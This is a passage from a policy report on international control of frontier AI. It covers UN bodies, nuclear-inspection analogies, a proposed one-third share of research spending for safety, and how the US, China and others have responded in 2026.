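More countries joined during the following month. By 22 October, the Commission and 30 countries supported the call, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). Reports that month of more than 30 leaders therefore almost certainly refer to both the original and later signatories.

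Støre and Stubb held a first online meeting on 28 October, attended by leaders from 31 countries, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, made the most concrete suggestions. He wanted to open the network of AI safety institutes to every willing country, write voluntary guidelines for critical areas, and have countries recognise one another's safety evaluations. Experts from interested countries are due to discuss possible international mechanisms.

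Few of the signatories have any authority over a frontier developer, but the Netherlands has some over ASML, which supplies chipmaking equipment. If the Dutch government made ASML's sales conditional on the buyer's country joining the agency, it would affect even the largest powers. The government shows little sign of wanting to do this. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports Dutch opposition to a new measure that would restrict China's access to chips.

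A country that did not sign in September may still want international rules. France went on to organise the Paris Call, and it was the only one of the six signatory states listed by BetaKit that had not signed the Norwegian and Finnish text at the start. Britain wants to form its own coalition through its G20 presidency. On 12 November it also signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a non-binding text in which the two countries plan to share testing methods and look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. The autumn's three efforts overlap, but together they do not amount to an agency, and the same two governments are missing from all three.

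The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thinks the approach is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argues that politicians are losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking. He says executives facing prison or fines in the billions would soon stop behaving irresponsibly.

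As Spielkamp says, governments can prosecute a break-in without an agency, and negotiations would be a poor excuse for not doing so. But prosecution works best for harm that has already happened and that investigators can trace to a company. It would not help the EU find out what a Chinese laboratory is training, or reassure China about an American one.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The "existing international mechanisms" in the call include two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel assesses existing research and publishes an annual report, with shorter briefs on particular topics in between. It can describe the choices that governments face but does not tell them what to choose. It is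 separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the brief on verification.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the report argues that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel itself has this problem because it relies on what researchers and companies choose to share, and some of the most important evidence, such as how far AI has taken over a company's research, never leaves the company. Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the panel's first brief in September, he invited experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute. Those experts can decline, or contribute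 only what their employers allow.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society. Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations that led to it, and the UN launched it in New York on 25 September 2025, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025). It first met in full in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Commission's Roberto Viola called this the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI governance.

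Every country can speak at the Dialogue, including the many outside the network of institutes. But participants only exchange views and cannot adopt binding rules. The United States took part only at working level. Its delegate spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, while Viola warned of a race to the bottom.

An agency could build on these bodies for part of its work. The panel could plausibly propose capability thresholds, since its members do not answer to any one government, and the Dialogue could debate those thresholds. Neither body has inspectors or can act fast enough to handle an emergency. Their mandates also exclude military AI, so a government could put its most dangerous project beyond their reach by moving it into its defence ministry.

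### A body led by the United States

In May 2026, OpenAI supported a governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It could also keep the two governments talking when relations are bad.

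None of these tasks involves inspections, so the body would be much weaker than the authority that OpenAI's leaders described in 2023. But it would be easier to set up, and including China as a member is a strength. OpenAI has been inconsistent about including China, which is missing from the list of national institutes in its September proposal on standards.

American leadership is the harder problem. The United States has tried before to design an international authority for a technology it dominated. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to processing plants, and license and inspect the rest. Under the Baruch Plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

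The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first. It also refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch had asked the weaker side to open its territory and stop its programme before the stronger side gave anything up. A Chinese official might likewise see a limit on frontier AI as a way to freeze the American lead, especially if the United States also chaired the agency. But the gap is smaller this time. If Chinese models trail by only about eight months, China would lose less by stopping where it is, and the United States would lose less by sharing the chair. Both governments could also take on the same obligations on the same day, which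 was hardly possible when only one side had bombs.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA began work in 1957 with a more modest mandate than the authority Baruch had proposed. It owns no nuclear plants. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations by counting and weighing items, taking samples, and installing seals and cameras. They use a fixed unit called a significant quantity, which for plutonium is eight kilograms, about enough for one bomb. For material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

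An AI agency could define a significant quantity of computing in the same way. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the significant quantity would be 32,000 chips, enough to perform that much computation in 90 days, and the agency would have to account for every group of that size well within 90 days. A state that gathered more chips could reach the limit sooner, so inspectors would have to visit the largest sites most often.

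An AI agency that could inspect only declared data centres would repeat the mistake behind the IAEA's worst failure. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, the agency drew up a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites.

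The inspectors' power rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Nine countries are nuclear-armed today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty.

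Belfield adapts both institutions to AI in a plan with four parts, which governments could build up over years or decades:

1. **National regulation.** Developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and national institutes and other independent bodies test the models for dangerous capabilities, effects on society, security and loss of control. Governments could later require approval before training or release.
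2. **An International AI Agency**, which would harmonise the national rules and monitor how well each country applies them.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement**, modelled on the NPT. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.
4. **A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies**, which would carry out frontier training runs.

The order is sensible, because national regulation is useful even if no agency follows. In the second part, the agency would mostly check regulators and leave them to check companies, so it could be fairly small. The third part gives countries a reason to join. A government that wants chips for its hospitals and banks might accept a lot of oversight to get them.

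This incentive is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most of the chips, and China is trying to make its own. The fourth part could also undermine the second. Belfield thinks an allied project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by technology companies or a single state, but it would leave Chinese officials dealing with an agency whose leading members were building frontier AI together without China.

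The NPT is a similarly flawed model for an AI agency. It does not require the five nuclear powers to accept the inspections that other members must accept, and the IAEA spends most of its effort on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency modeled on the NPT would inspect Kenya and Latvia but exempt the United States and China, where a dangerous system is most likely to appear first.

Enforcement has the same weak point. When the IAEA's board finds a country in breach, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto sanctions. The procedure is slow even against a country without a veto. Iranian dissidents revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in August 2002, the board found Iran in breach three years later, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. An AI developer could train several generations of models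 in that time. An agency would need penalties that members apply automatically, such as cutting off chip sales, or it would have to rely on each side's threat to stop limiting its own AI development if the other breaks the agreement.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many proposals begin with suppliers and facilities because the comparison with nuclear technology is strongest there, though it weakens once a model exists.

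| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers** | 6 to 59 makers of each sensitive good | One to three firms at many steps of chip production |
| **Facilities** | Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants | Large data centres, at least for today's training runs |
| **What inspectors count** | Kilograms of material; the amount needed for a bomb hardly changes | Chips and FLOP; the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling |
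| **Copying** | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |
| **Owners** | Mostly states and heavily regulated utilities | Private companies in competition with one another |
| **Civilian use** | Ordinary reactor fuel needs further processing before it can go into a bomb | The same model can serve customers and attack computers |

The most serious difference is that a model's weights can be copied. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 30,000 chips 90 days to train. Stored at one byte per parameter, its weights fill 400 gigabytes. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, so a thief could run the whole model on a single eight-chip server, which is below even the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. An agency might control who trains new models, but it could do little about a stolen one, so rules on protecting weights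 would have to be among its first standards.

Private ownership is a more manageable problem. Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants already have to respect commercial secrets, and operators and the IAEA have agreed on limits to what inspectors see in the centrifuge halls. AI companies would want similar limits, but the agency would have to keep renegotiating them because these companies change their equipment and methods much more often than enrichment plants do.

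The NPT's bargain is hard to apply to frontier AI because the same model can serve both civilian and harmful uses. The NPT could offer countries reactors because a country with a power station still has to do more work to build a bomb. An agency that rewarded members with model weights would spread the capability it was meant to contain. It could instead offer supervised access through a cloud service, as companies do with their customers, but members would then depend on whoever ran the service, and many middle powers hope to escape such dependence.

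### Building frontier AI together

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development*, published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, proposes that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", pool computing capacity, energy, data and researchers to build their own competitive frontier models. Uppsala University (2026) restated the case in August. A mid-sized country that adopts foreign AI risks having its service restricted, its data stolen or the best capabilities withheld. If it avoids foreign AI, it may fall irreversibly behind economically and militarily. The limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models in 2026 made the risk of restrictions more credible.

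The case that a joint project could keep up is weaker. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and other bridge powers probably have enough existing and planned computing capacity to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that staying at the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. The summary in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) values the EU's planned facilities at more than €20 billion and gives the same shares of world computing capacity that Miailhe quoted without a source. By those figures, all the countries other than the United States and China could together pool about a tenth of the world's capacity. If five American companies split the American share of 75% equally, each would have 15%, about one and a half times the entire pool.

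The blueprint gives a more hopeful assessment of talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who left long ago for American companies, so the plan depends on the project being inspiring enough to persuade some of them to return.

Twelve European countries had a similar hope when they founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. They wanted to stop losing physicists to the United States, and none could afford the largest accelerators alone. Members pay according to their national income, and the laboratory's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN became the world's leading laboratory in its field, so countries with limited means can catch up with a superpower in an expensive science.

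But CERN had advantages that a frontier AI project would lack. No company was racing it to find new particles. An accelerator is useful for decades, whereas AI chips are outdated within a few years. CERN's budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, far less than frontier training may soon cost. Openness is also a large part of why CERN's members trust one another, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless.

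CERN is a better model for a joint laboratory that studies safety. Such a laboratory could publish nearly everything, would not need to match the largest training runs, and would give scientists from smaller countries experience they could later use as inspectors. But it would not reduce dependence on American models, so it would not satisfy governments whose main concern is sovereignty.

A multinational frontier project would not fully end that dependence either, since it would still need chips of mostly American design. It would also add another competitor to the race, and an agreement between three parties is harder to keep than one between two. The bridge powers could compensate for this by opening their own data centres to multinational inspectors from the first day. They would risk fewer secrets than the leaders, and the United States and China could watch the inspections work before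 deciding whether to allow them at home.

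## A fixed share of research spending for safety

An international agency could make a developer slow down without getting it to do more safety research. Reserving a fixed share of research spending for safety addresses that research directly. The share usually proposed is one third, which comes from the 2023 consensus paper.

In the version of their paper that *Science* published in 2024, Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets, "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", on safety and ethical use. VentureBeat reported almost the same wording in October 2023, so the demand remained in the paper after revision.

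They argue that models do not automatically become safer as they improve. More computing power can make a model more capable, but finding out whether it is honest, or how it reaches its answers, takes separate research, some of which is harder with larger models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They do not calculate what solving these problems would cost, so their figure of one third is a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of need.

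If the other two thirds all go to capability work, a one-third share gives safety half as much. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023). Gillian Hadfield, another co-author, says in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* that a third "should be the minimum".

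Participants in the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held the same month the paper was released, also asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their research spending to safety. In the same statement, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Some of the same people contributed to both texts, so the statement adds little independent support for the figure.

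### What one third would cost

Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year on AI research, $1 billion of it on safety. It could raise safety's share to one third by moving $9 billion from capability work to safety. Or it could keep capability spending at $29 billion and add $13.5 billion for safety, bringing safety spending to $14.5 billion, half of what it spends on capabilities. The table also shows the one-to-one ratio.

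| | Safety ($ billion) | Capability ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| **One third, by moving money** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **One third, by adding money** | 14.5 | 29 | 43.5 |
| **One to one, by moving money** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **One to one, by adding money** | 29 | 29 | 58 |

A developer can meet the required share by moving money from capability research to safety or by adding new money for safety. Moving money cuts capability spending by 31%, which makes the share a mild form of pacing, while adding money does not slow capability research. A rule that sets only the share leaves this choice to the developer, and rich developers will prefer to add money.

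The developer could also comply more cheaply by classifying $12 billion of its training runs as a cost of producing commercial models rather than as research. Its research budget would then fall to $18 billion, one third of which is $6 billion, and it would have to find only $5 billion more. Anyone drafting such a rule would therefore have to define research as carefully as safety.

It is uncertain how much a 31% cut in compute for capability research would slow AI progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the speed of this research grows with the square root of the compute it uses. On that assumption, halving the compute would slow the research by 29%, and a 31% cut would slow it by 17%.

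Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also considers an option that the table leaves out, which is to run safety experiments on chips that now serve customers. The model starts with a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If the extra compute for safety comes from the customers' share, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release once it is finished.

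Which source of compute for safety harms customers less depends mainly on how many of those chips they would eventually get. In Gan's baseline, taking the compute from capability research harms them less if they would end up with less than 63.5% of all compute. The same is true for a developer that already devotes more than about 64% of its compute to research. In one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, so its compute for safety should probably come from capability research.

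In the model, shifting extra compute from customers to safety research, mostly in the early months, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Both the 75% and the rate at which safety research reduces danger are assumptions borrowed from a scenario. The advantage of acting early depends less on the exact numbers. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risk, so spending more at the start works slightly better than spending a constant share. Gan finds that committing to a constant share in advance does almost as well, unless safety work also makes models more capable.

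### Money, staff or compute

A developer can report very different safety shares depending on what it measures. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 researchers work on safety but use only 2% of its research chips, and chips account for four-fifths of the research budget and staff for the rest. Safety then gets 10% of the staff, 2% of the compute and 3.6% of the money. All three figures are accurate, but a company free to choose would report the staff share because it is the highest.

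It is harder to settle what counts as safety research. The consensus paper's list includes understanding models' inner workings, testing for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference of researchers in Singapore, divides the research into three groups: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment.

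Both lists could cover ordinary product improvements. Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, for example, makes it more trustworthy, but customers would have paid for that anyway. If such work counts, a company might meet much of its quota without changing its plans. Excluding it would require officials to separate commercial reliability from safety, although the same experiment may serve both. A workable compromise might be to count only work on the severe risks named in a developer's published safety framework, though companies would then have a reason to name more risks.

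In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is 20% on top of the compute used to run the monitored models, not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for closer review.

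If the monitored work took up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would add another 2%. Monitoring may do more to prevent a second Hugging Face break-in than most published research, but it produces little knowledge that others can use. A safety share should probably not count it as research, just as a power station does not count its guards' wages as reactor research.

### What developers spend now

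The best company figure comes from Anthropic, which used 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety during a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research was 12%. If that week was typical, Anthropic would have to increase the 6% share more than fivefold to reach one third. But Anthropic chose the week and the definition, and no outsider has published a check of either number.

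In its draft prospectus for investors, Anthropic does not disclose how much it spends on safety research, but it acknowledges that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people.

The most complete count of safety staff, which is also the roughest, comes from a search of LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, did the search at the request of a Bloomberg columnist after the leading laboratories declined to give her any numbers. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%.

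Glass.ai counted generously by including temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards, but it must have missed staff whose profiles do not mention safety. The 11,000 also include people outside research, so the safety share of research staff is presumably higher than 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but offered no alternative figures. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of its safety staff.

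At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This would nearly double a safety staff of 119. However, the two figures may cover different kinds of work, and some of the transferred employees will protect the company's own secrets.

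Publications are the easiest thing to count. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers) at the venues it studied, so the old estimate of 1–3% is out of date. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found much higher shares for January 2020 to March 2025, at 20% of corporate papers (255 of 1,272) and 14% of academic papers (438 of 3,140). It counted only papers on generative AI and included work on reliability, which probably explains most of the gap.

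These figures do not show that companies devote a fifth of their effort to safety, because companies have good reasons to publish safety work and keep capability work secret, and a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or several million. The demand for one third concerns money, which the figures do not measure. Outsiders cannot currently tell what fraction of its research budget any leading developer spends on safety.

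### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Those terms were weaker than they sounded because they referred only to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, it has 27 times as much after three years, and a fifth of the original stock is then only 0.7% of the total.

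OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, too soon for this to matter, and both leaders left. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving the promised amount. OpenAI has not published records that would let anyone check. The pledge had no yearly schedule, no definition of qualifying work and no outside auditor, so even a company that kept it would have had trouble proving it.

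### Public money

The demand also applied to governments, whose safety budgets are small. In 2024 the University of Oxford compared the American AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. The institute's successor, CAISI, was due to receive about the same amount as the institute in 2026. The developer in the earlier example would have to spend a thousand times that amount on safety each year to meet its quota.

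Britain has been more generous, with its £360 million for AISI. Much of AISI's work is testing, which both lists of safety research include. In July 2025, AISI also launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million from government, companies and philanthropists that gives grants to outside researchers.

These sums do not show whether any government comes near one third, because that depends on its total spending on AI research, which is often spread across many ministries and universities. A government that spent $3 billion a year on AI research would have to spend $1 billion on safety. Read literally, the Dialogues' version would not count spending on AISI's staff, because it covers only academic and non-profit research.

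### Would a quota buy more safety?

A developer that has to spend $9 billion on safety work can relabel some of what it already does, and a regulator who knows less about the research will struggle to object. The most practical answer comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a paper by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. It would let companies decide what counts as safety work but make them publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. A company that did capability research under this heading would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

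Auditors would then mostly have to check that the company had published everything. The minimum for safety would start at 5% of all compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% if the rule works. A further 70% would go to serving outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research. Safety would therefore get five-sixths of the compute used for research, far more than the one third that Bengio and colleagues want.

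Publishing safety research also has drawbacks. Companies might keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and safety research on outdated systems is less useful. Foreign developers would also read the results and might use them to make their models safer, which would be a benefit, or more capable, which would be a problem.

It may well be impossible to keep safety research from also advancing capabilities. Training models on people's ratings of their answers was partly safety research, and it also helped turn raw language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. The AI Futures Project assumes, for illustration, that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research. Under its proposal, that would double the effective effort on capabilities. Auditors could estimate how much each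 company gains and adjust the minimum, but the estimates would be very rough.

Spillovers are a reason to choose safety projects carefully, and they weaken the case for a large quota more than for a small one. Tests for dangerous capabilities and tools for verification, which IDAIS in its Venice statement asked independent researchers to develop, carry less of this risk because they do not directly make a model more capable.

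A shortage of people is a more immediate obstacle. If Glass.ai's count is roughly right, the average leading laboratory employs fewer than 100 safety staff, so an extra $9 billion for one laboratory would come to more than $90 million per person. If the laboratory spent the money quickly, much of it would go to higher salaries for the same researchers.

Supporters can reply that much of the money can go to compute, since some safety research needs large experiments, and that AI systems now do part of the work. Anthropic's higher safety share in AI-driven research is consistent with this. Capable engineers can also change fields. Many of the people Anthropic had already moved to safety work by November came from the teams that train and run its models. Raising the requirement gradually would also help. Starting from 3%, a requirement that rose by five percentage points a year would reach one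 third in about six years. That pace would be sensible for universities, but it is too slow for anyone who expects automated research to become dangerous within a year or two.

The hardest objection to answer is that a quota measures effort rather than results. A wasteful team fills it faster than an efficient one, and a company could spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the main problems in time. A fixed share makes sense only as a supplement to rules about what a company may build and release.

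### Alternatives to a fixed share

No government appears to have adopted a safety share, either for companies or for its own research budget. Laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois cover what developers assess and report, but let developers decide how much to spend on safety. There are several other ways to pursue the same goal, and some could start sooner.

**Mandatory disclosure** would be the easiest option. Regulators could add a line for safety to the report GovAI proposes on how companies divide their research budgets between people and compute. They would still have to define safety, but a poor definition would do less damage if no quota depended on it. Embedded evaluators could check a sample of the projects behind each company's figure. After a few years, governments would know whether companies normally spend 3% or 15% of their research budgets on safety, and they should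 know this before requiring 33%.

**A levy** would give the money to an independent fund. The fund would choose the projects, so the company could not relabel its other work as safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A levy of 3% on the $30 billion developer would bring in $900 million a year, ninety times CAISI's budget. But the fund's researchers would need access to frontier models, and developers might offer less of it if they felt they had already paid others to work on safety.

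Public funding has the clearest economic justification. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and benefits everyone, so companies will probably do too little of it. This applies less to small improvements in a company's own product, which the company can profit from. Governments also have a reason to let others pay, since a method discovered in Britain also protects Canada and Japan. An agreement on minimum contributions would therefore help, even if the required share were well below a third.

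**Conditional incentives** would not affect spending until AI research became dangerous. The Institute for Progress's pacing scheme works this way, using risk thresholds. This avoids paying for research that turns out to be unnecessary, but safety research takes time, and a company that starts only at the threshold may get results too late.

**Required results** would let a developer spend as much or as little as it needs to show that a model is safe enough. OpenAI describes a voluntary version in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model starts in sealed test environments, then goes to employees and then to the public, and it must pass a safety review before each step. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, but it sets the requirements and judges the evidence itself.

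The AI Futures Project would have outside assessors with employee-level access make that judgement. A government could then cap the risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. That cap would still be very permissive. Three companies at the cap would together have about a 40% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 17 months, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The assessors' estimates would also be far more subjective than a count of chips or dollars.

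Still, a cap on risk penalises what the one-third demand is meant to prevent, and it gives companies a reason to find cheap ways of being safe. But the AI Futures Project points out that a company trying to stay under a monthly limit will work on this month's dangers and may neglect research that would produce results only in several years. A modest levy or public fund could support that research without anyone having to decide what fraction of a company's budget counts as safety.

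## How governments have responded

Governments have said more about standards, monitoring and an international agency than about a safety share. A different group of countries supported each of three texts from autumn 2026: the call for control of frontier AI led by Norway and Finland, the Paris Call on testing and incident reports, and the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains. The first column counts only the original signatories of its text; about ten more countries joined later.

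| | Call for control (September) | Paris Call (November) | San Francisco Declaration (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No | No | Yes |
| **China** | No | No | No |
| **European Commission, Germany** | Yes | No | Reportedly due to sign later |
| **Netherlands** | Yes | Yes | Reportedly due to sign later |
| **France** | No | Yes | No |
| **Canada, Finland, Norway** | Yes | Yes | No |
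| **United Kingdom, Japan** | No | Probably not | Yes |
| **India** | No | No | Yes |
| **Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates** | Yes | No | Yes |

### The United States

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

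The administration also argues that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

This argument has some merit, because the side with the stronger model can find and fix weaknesses in its software before the other side's hackers exploit them. But it is a better argument against a long pause than against testing. If Chinese models trail by about eight months, a month of testing before each release would use up at most an eighth of the lead, and developers can work on the next model during the testing.

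The voluntary access process of June 2026 gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before release. Brookings points out that the executive order behind it rules out compulsory licensing and does not specify what officials should evaluate. The order gives the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies, while NIST, which houses the testing centre CAISI, only advises.

The White House accord of 29 September, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary, so the government cannot punish a company that ignores it. It may still help, because a company that has publicly accepted auditors will find it harder to argue against a law requiring them.

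Officials have been much tougher about keeping models away from foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so after the June export control directive it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The directive raised questions about the evidence behind it and how to get it reviewed. The administration seems to object less to controls on AI than to controls that other countries would help run, which would explain why Bessent took part in the Paris meeting but his government did not sign the text.

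Some members of Congress want far stronger measures. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari, quoted by VOA, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, but President Trump has two years left in office and could veto a law requiring either.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. The United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*, they pledged to keep sensitive technologies and know-how away from hostile buyers, and to protect infrastructure such as ports, communications networks and energy supplies.

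The signatories also plan five working groups on subjects such as "pro-innovation" policy and AI adoption, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign a week later.

The declaration protects the inputs to AI but does little about what developers build with them. The coalition could still be useful for monitoring, because it includes most of the countries needed for a register of AI chips. The United States and South Korea are home to the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, joined Pax Silica in June. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, endorsed the coalition's principles in a separate statement.

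But China would be unlikely to trust a register run by a group that exists partly to deny it technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

Pax Silica's members may have limited enthusiasm for it. Experts at a private Brookings meeting in July questioned what it had to offer and said that many signatories wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models. The United Arab Emirates seems more comfortable with it. An editorial in The National describes the San Francisco Declaration and a declaration on children's safety that the country signed in Paris as two of several commitments that together protect against different risks.

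### China

China is promoting its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Its headquarters will probably be there too. Chinese officials say WAICO is meant to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap", and they contrast it with exclusive clubs.

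Many governments want help building AI capacity. Before the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with few data centres or AI engineers may reasonably care more about gaining them than about monitoring those in other countries.

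The experts at the Brookings meeting were sceptical of WAICO. It had no Western members and few African ones, and they thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. These releases make monitoring harder, because nobody can recall an open model or reliably track its use.

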